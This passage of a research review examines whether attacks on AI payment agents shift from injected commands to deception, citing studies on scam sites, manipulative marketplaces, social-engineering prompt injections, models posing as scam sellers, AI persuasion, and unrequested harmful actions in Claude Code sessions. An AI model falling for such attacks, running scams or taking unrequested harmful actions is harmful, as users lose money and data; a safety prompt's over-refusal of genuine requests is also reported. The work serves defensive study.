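Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, where they could have checked the seller's claims, but neither did so in any of the 100 attempts.

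When the user's request included one added sentence warning that some sites may be scams, three of the models fell for scams 24 percentage points less often. The warning also lowered the completion rate for honest tasks by three points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

Asking the models directly whether a site was a scam worked even better. They recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them earlier. A provider could therefore have a model check for scams this way before every purchase, but the models also wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest sites on average. If ten of every 1,000 sellers were fraudulent, the check would catch nearly all ten and also flag about 40 honest ones.

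These results favour a partial shift, because deception looks much easier to reduce in agents than it has been among bank customers. The support is only moderate because the scammers couldn't rewrite their sites in response to the warning, and most of the models were the cheaper versions in their families. The study also had no human comparison, so we can't tell from it whether Martin would have done better than his agent.

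### Lies and commands across model generations

An early result is evidence against newer models resisting commands but not lies, a pattern that would give attackers a growing reason to lie. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses run by other agents. Some businesses used false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as system instructions.

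GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the manipulators, and injected commands frequently won them every payment. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. The models that better resisted commands generally resisted lies better too. This is evidence against a shift from commands to lies, but it is weak because the businesses never revised their tactics and the worst outcome was a poor choice of restaurant or contractor.

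All the models, including the resistant ones, also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. A fraudster with an unremarkable false offer might therefore succeed just by answering faster than honest sellers.

A more recent test separates lies from commands more clearly. In He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, a language model posed as someone the user might trust and sent messages to the user's agent, which controlled simulated money and passwords. The attacker usually began with a small request and worked up, much as investment scammers do. He and colleagues ran each task once with deception alone and once with injected commands added. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the 160 Chinese tasks, the only ones on which they tested GPT-6:

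| Model | Deception alone | Deception plus injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Deception alone succeeded about as often against GPT-6 as against GPT-5.4, with a difference of about two tasks in 160, while attacks with commands succeeded over a third less often. A shift to deception would require this kind of uneven progress, but the comparison covers only one pair of models in one language. Deception succeeded much more often against GPT-5.4 in English, at 43.1%. Injected commands also still more than doubled the success of attacks on GPT-6, so attackers had no reason to stop using them.

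The opposite happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that included the commands succeeded less than half as often, seemingly because the commands made the attacks easier for the model to recognise. An attacker would therefore do best to use the commands against GPT-6 but not against Opus 4.6. This favours the forecast that the analogy is misleading, because the best method depends on the model rather than on a general trend.

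On average, the agents verified only about 14.5% of the attacker's suspicious claims, although in the easier tasks they could have contacted the user's family, who would have denied the story. Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agents couldn't check with anyone. He et al. conclude that the ability to verify is the main defence. But the attackers in the harder tasks also knew far more about the user, and since the agents seldom verified anything, better-informed lies may explain part of the higher success rate.

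A safety instruction cut the success rate of deception attacks against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the model then refused 55% of genuine requests from real contacts, up from 45%. Training on simulated attacks balanced the two better. It reduced the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of genuine requests. This gives some support to a partial shift, because a provider can apply such training to every copy of a model at once.

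### Attackers who write like con artists

The only first-hand account of real attackers changing their methods comes from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as a command planted in a Wikipedia article. Models learned to ignore these, and the most effective attacks now "increasingly resemble social engineering". One example, a 2025 email that worked half the time in testing, read like a routine follow-up on a staffing matter and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's details to an outside address.

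This is only partly a move from hijacking to deceived approval, because the lie was about what someone had authorised. The closest match in payments is a fraud in which the customer is talked into giving away a passcode.

The account weakly supports a shift in method. OpenAI gives no counts or dates, and it attributes the change to models that got better at ignoring commands, not to holds or confirmations. Most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to extract private information, not money, so payment fraud may be the wrong place to look for the effect.

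Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison, because it can't remove the flaw and nobody expects scams to be eliminated. The Decoder called the comparison misleading.

Deception is also getting easier to carry out. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten ordinary models as sellers who offer a free item and charge only for delivery. Each model held 120 conversations with buyers played by the same model, ranging from trusting to guarded. Only one kind of buyer stopped the scam, and the most willing sellers got past that buyer by inventing an identity. In 472 of the 1,200 conversations, the seller identified the task as a scam in its reasoning or messages, which usually ended the attempt. Because models played the buyers, the results can't show how many people would pay.

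Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, measured what dishonesty earns when agents trade second-hand goods with one another. They had five models take turns running 20 of the 100 agents in a simulated market for a week. When they told these agents to exploit other traders, 33.4% of the agents' sales went through although the item was missing or worse than described, up from 15.4%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

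Incident counts can overstate fraud. The agents behind the 15.4% figure had only ordinary instructions, yet some tried to promise the same item to several buyers. A marketplace that recorded each case as a deceived approval would report many cases as fraud even though no person had set out to defraud anyone.

### An agent that passes on a false request

Once a seller has fooled Martin's agent, the agent has to put the offer to Martin, and it may be more persuasive than the seller. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, 2,888 people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, chatted with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had an unrelated chat, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with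 the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3p and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6p.

People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. In the experiments on political opinions, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied. Martin may not notice if his agent repeats something a seller made up.

This is only weak evidence that the shift will repeat, because the charity was real, the sums were tiny, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade but hadn't given it a false request to pass on. The AI's advantage also came from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and replies of about 55 words, it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. An AI has little room to persuade on an approval screen that shows only "Van, £2,000, good reviews", but plenty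 in a ten-minute chat about vans beforehand.

The AI's influence on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers didn't test people within days, so it is unclear whether the effects would fade during a payment hold.

### Losses in use

Almost all of these results come from tests with simulated money, hired testers or small bonuses. The nearest thing to evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

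These aren't rates for all sessions, and people who chose the classifier may have been doing different work. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm and didn't separate attacks from the agent's own mistakes. The comparison therefore suggests that automatic checks prevent some damage, but it doesn't favour any of the three forecasts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports monetary losses in these accounts. It is unclear whether any regulator or payment network publishes losses from payments made by AI agents, let alone separates losses caused by hijacking from those caused by deception. The loss figures from UK Finance and the FTC don't show whether an agent made the payment.

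Definitions could also blur a future split. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, so a company that counted incidents using this definition could put the hidden text used to rob Joan and the advert that fooled Martin in the same category.

The laboratory rates alone are not enough to estimate losses. An agent that pays 28% of the fraudulent sellers it meets could cost its users a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many it meets and how often it has to ask before paying.
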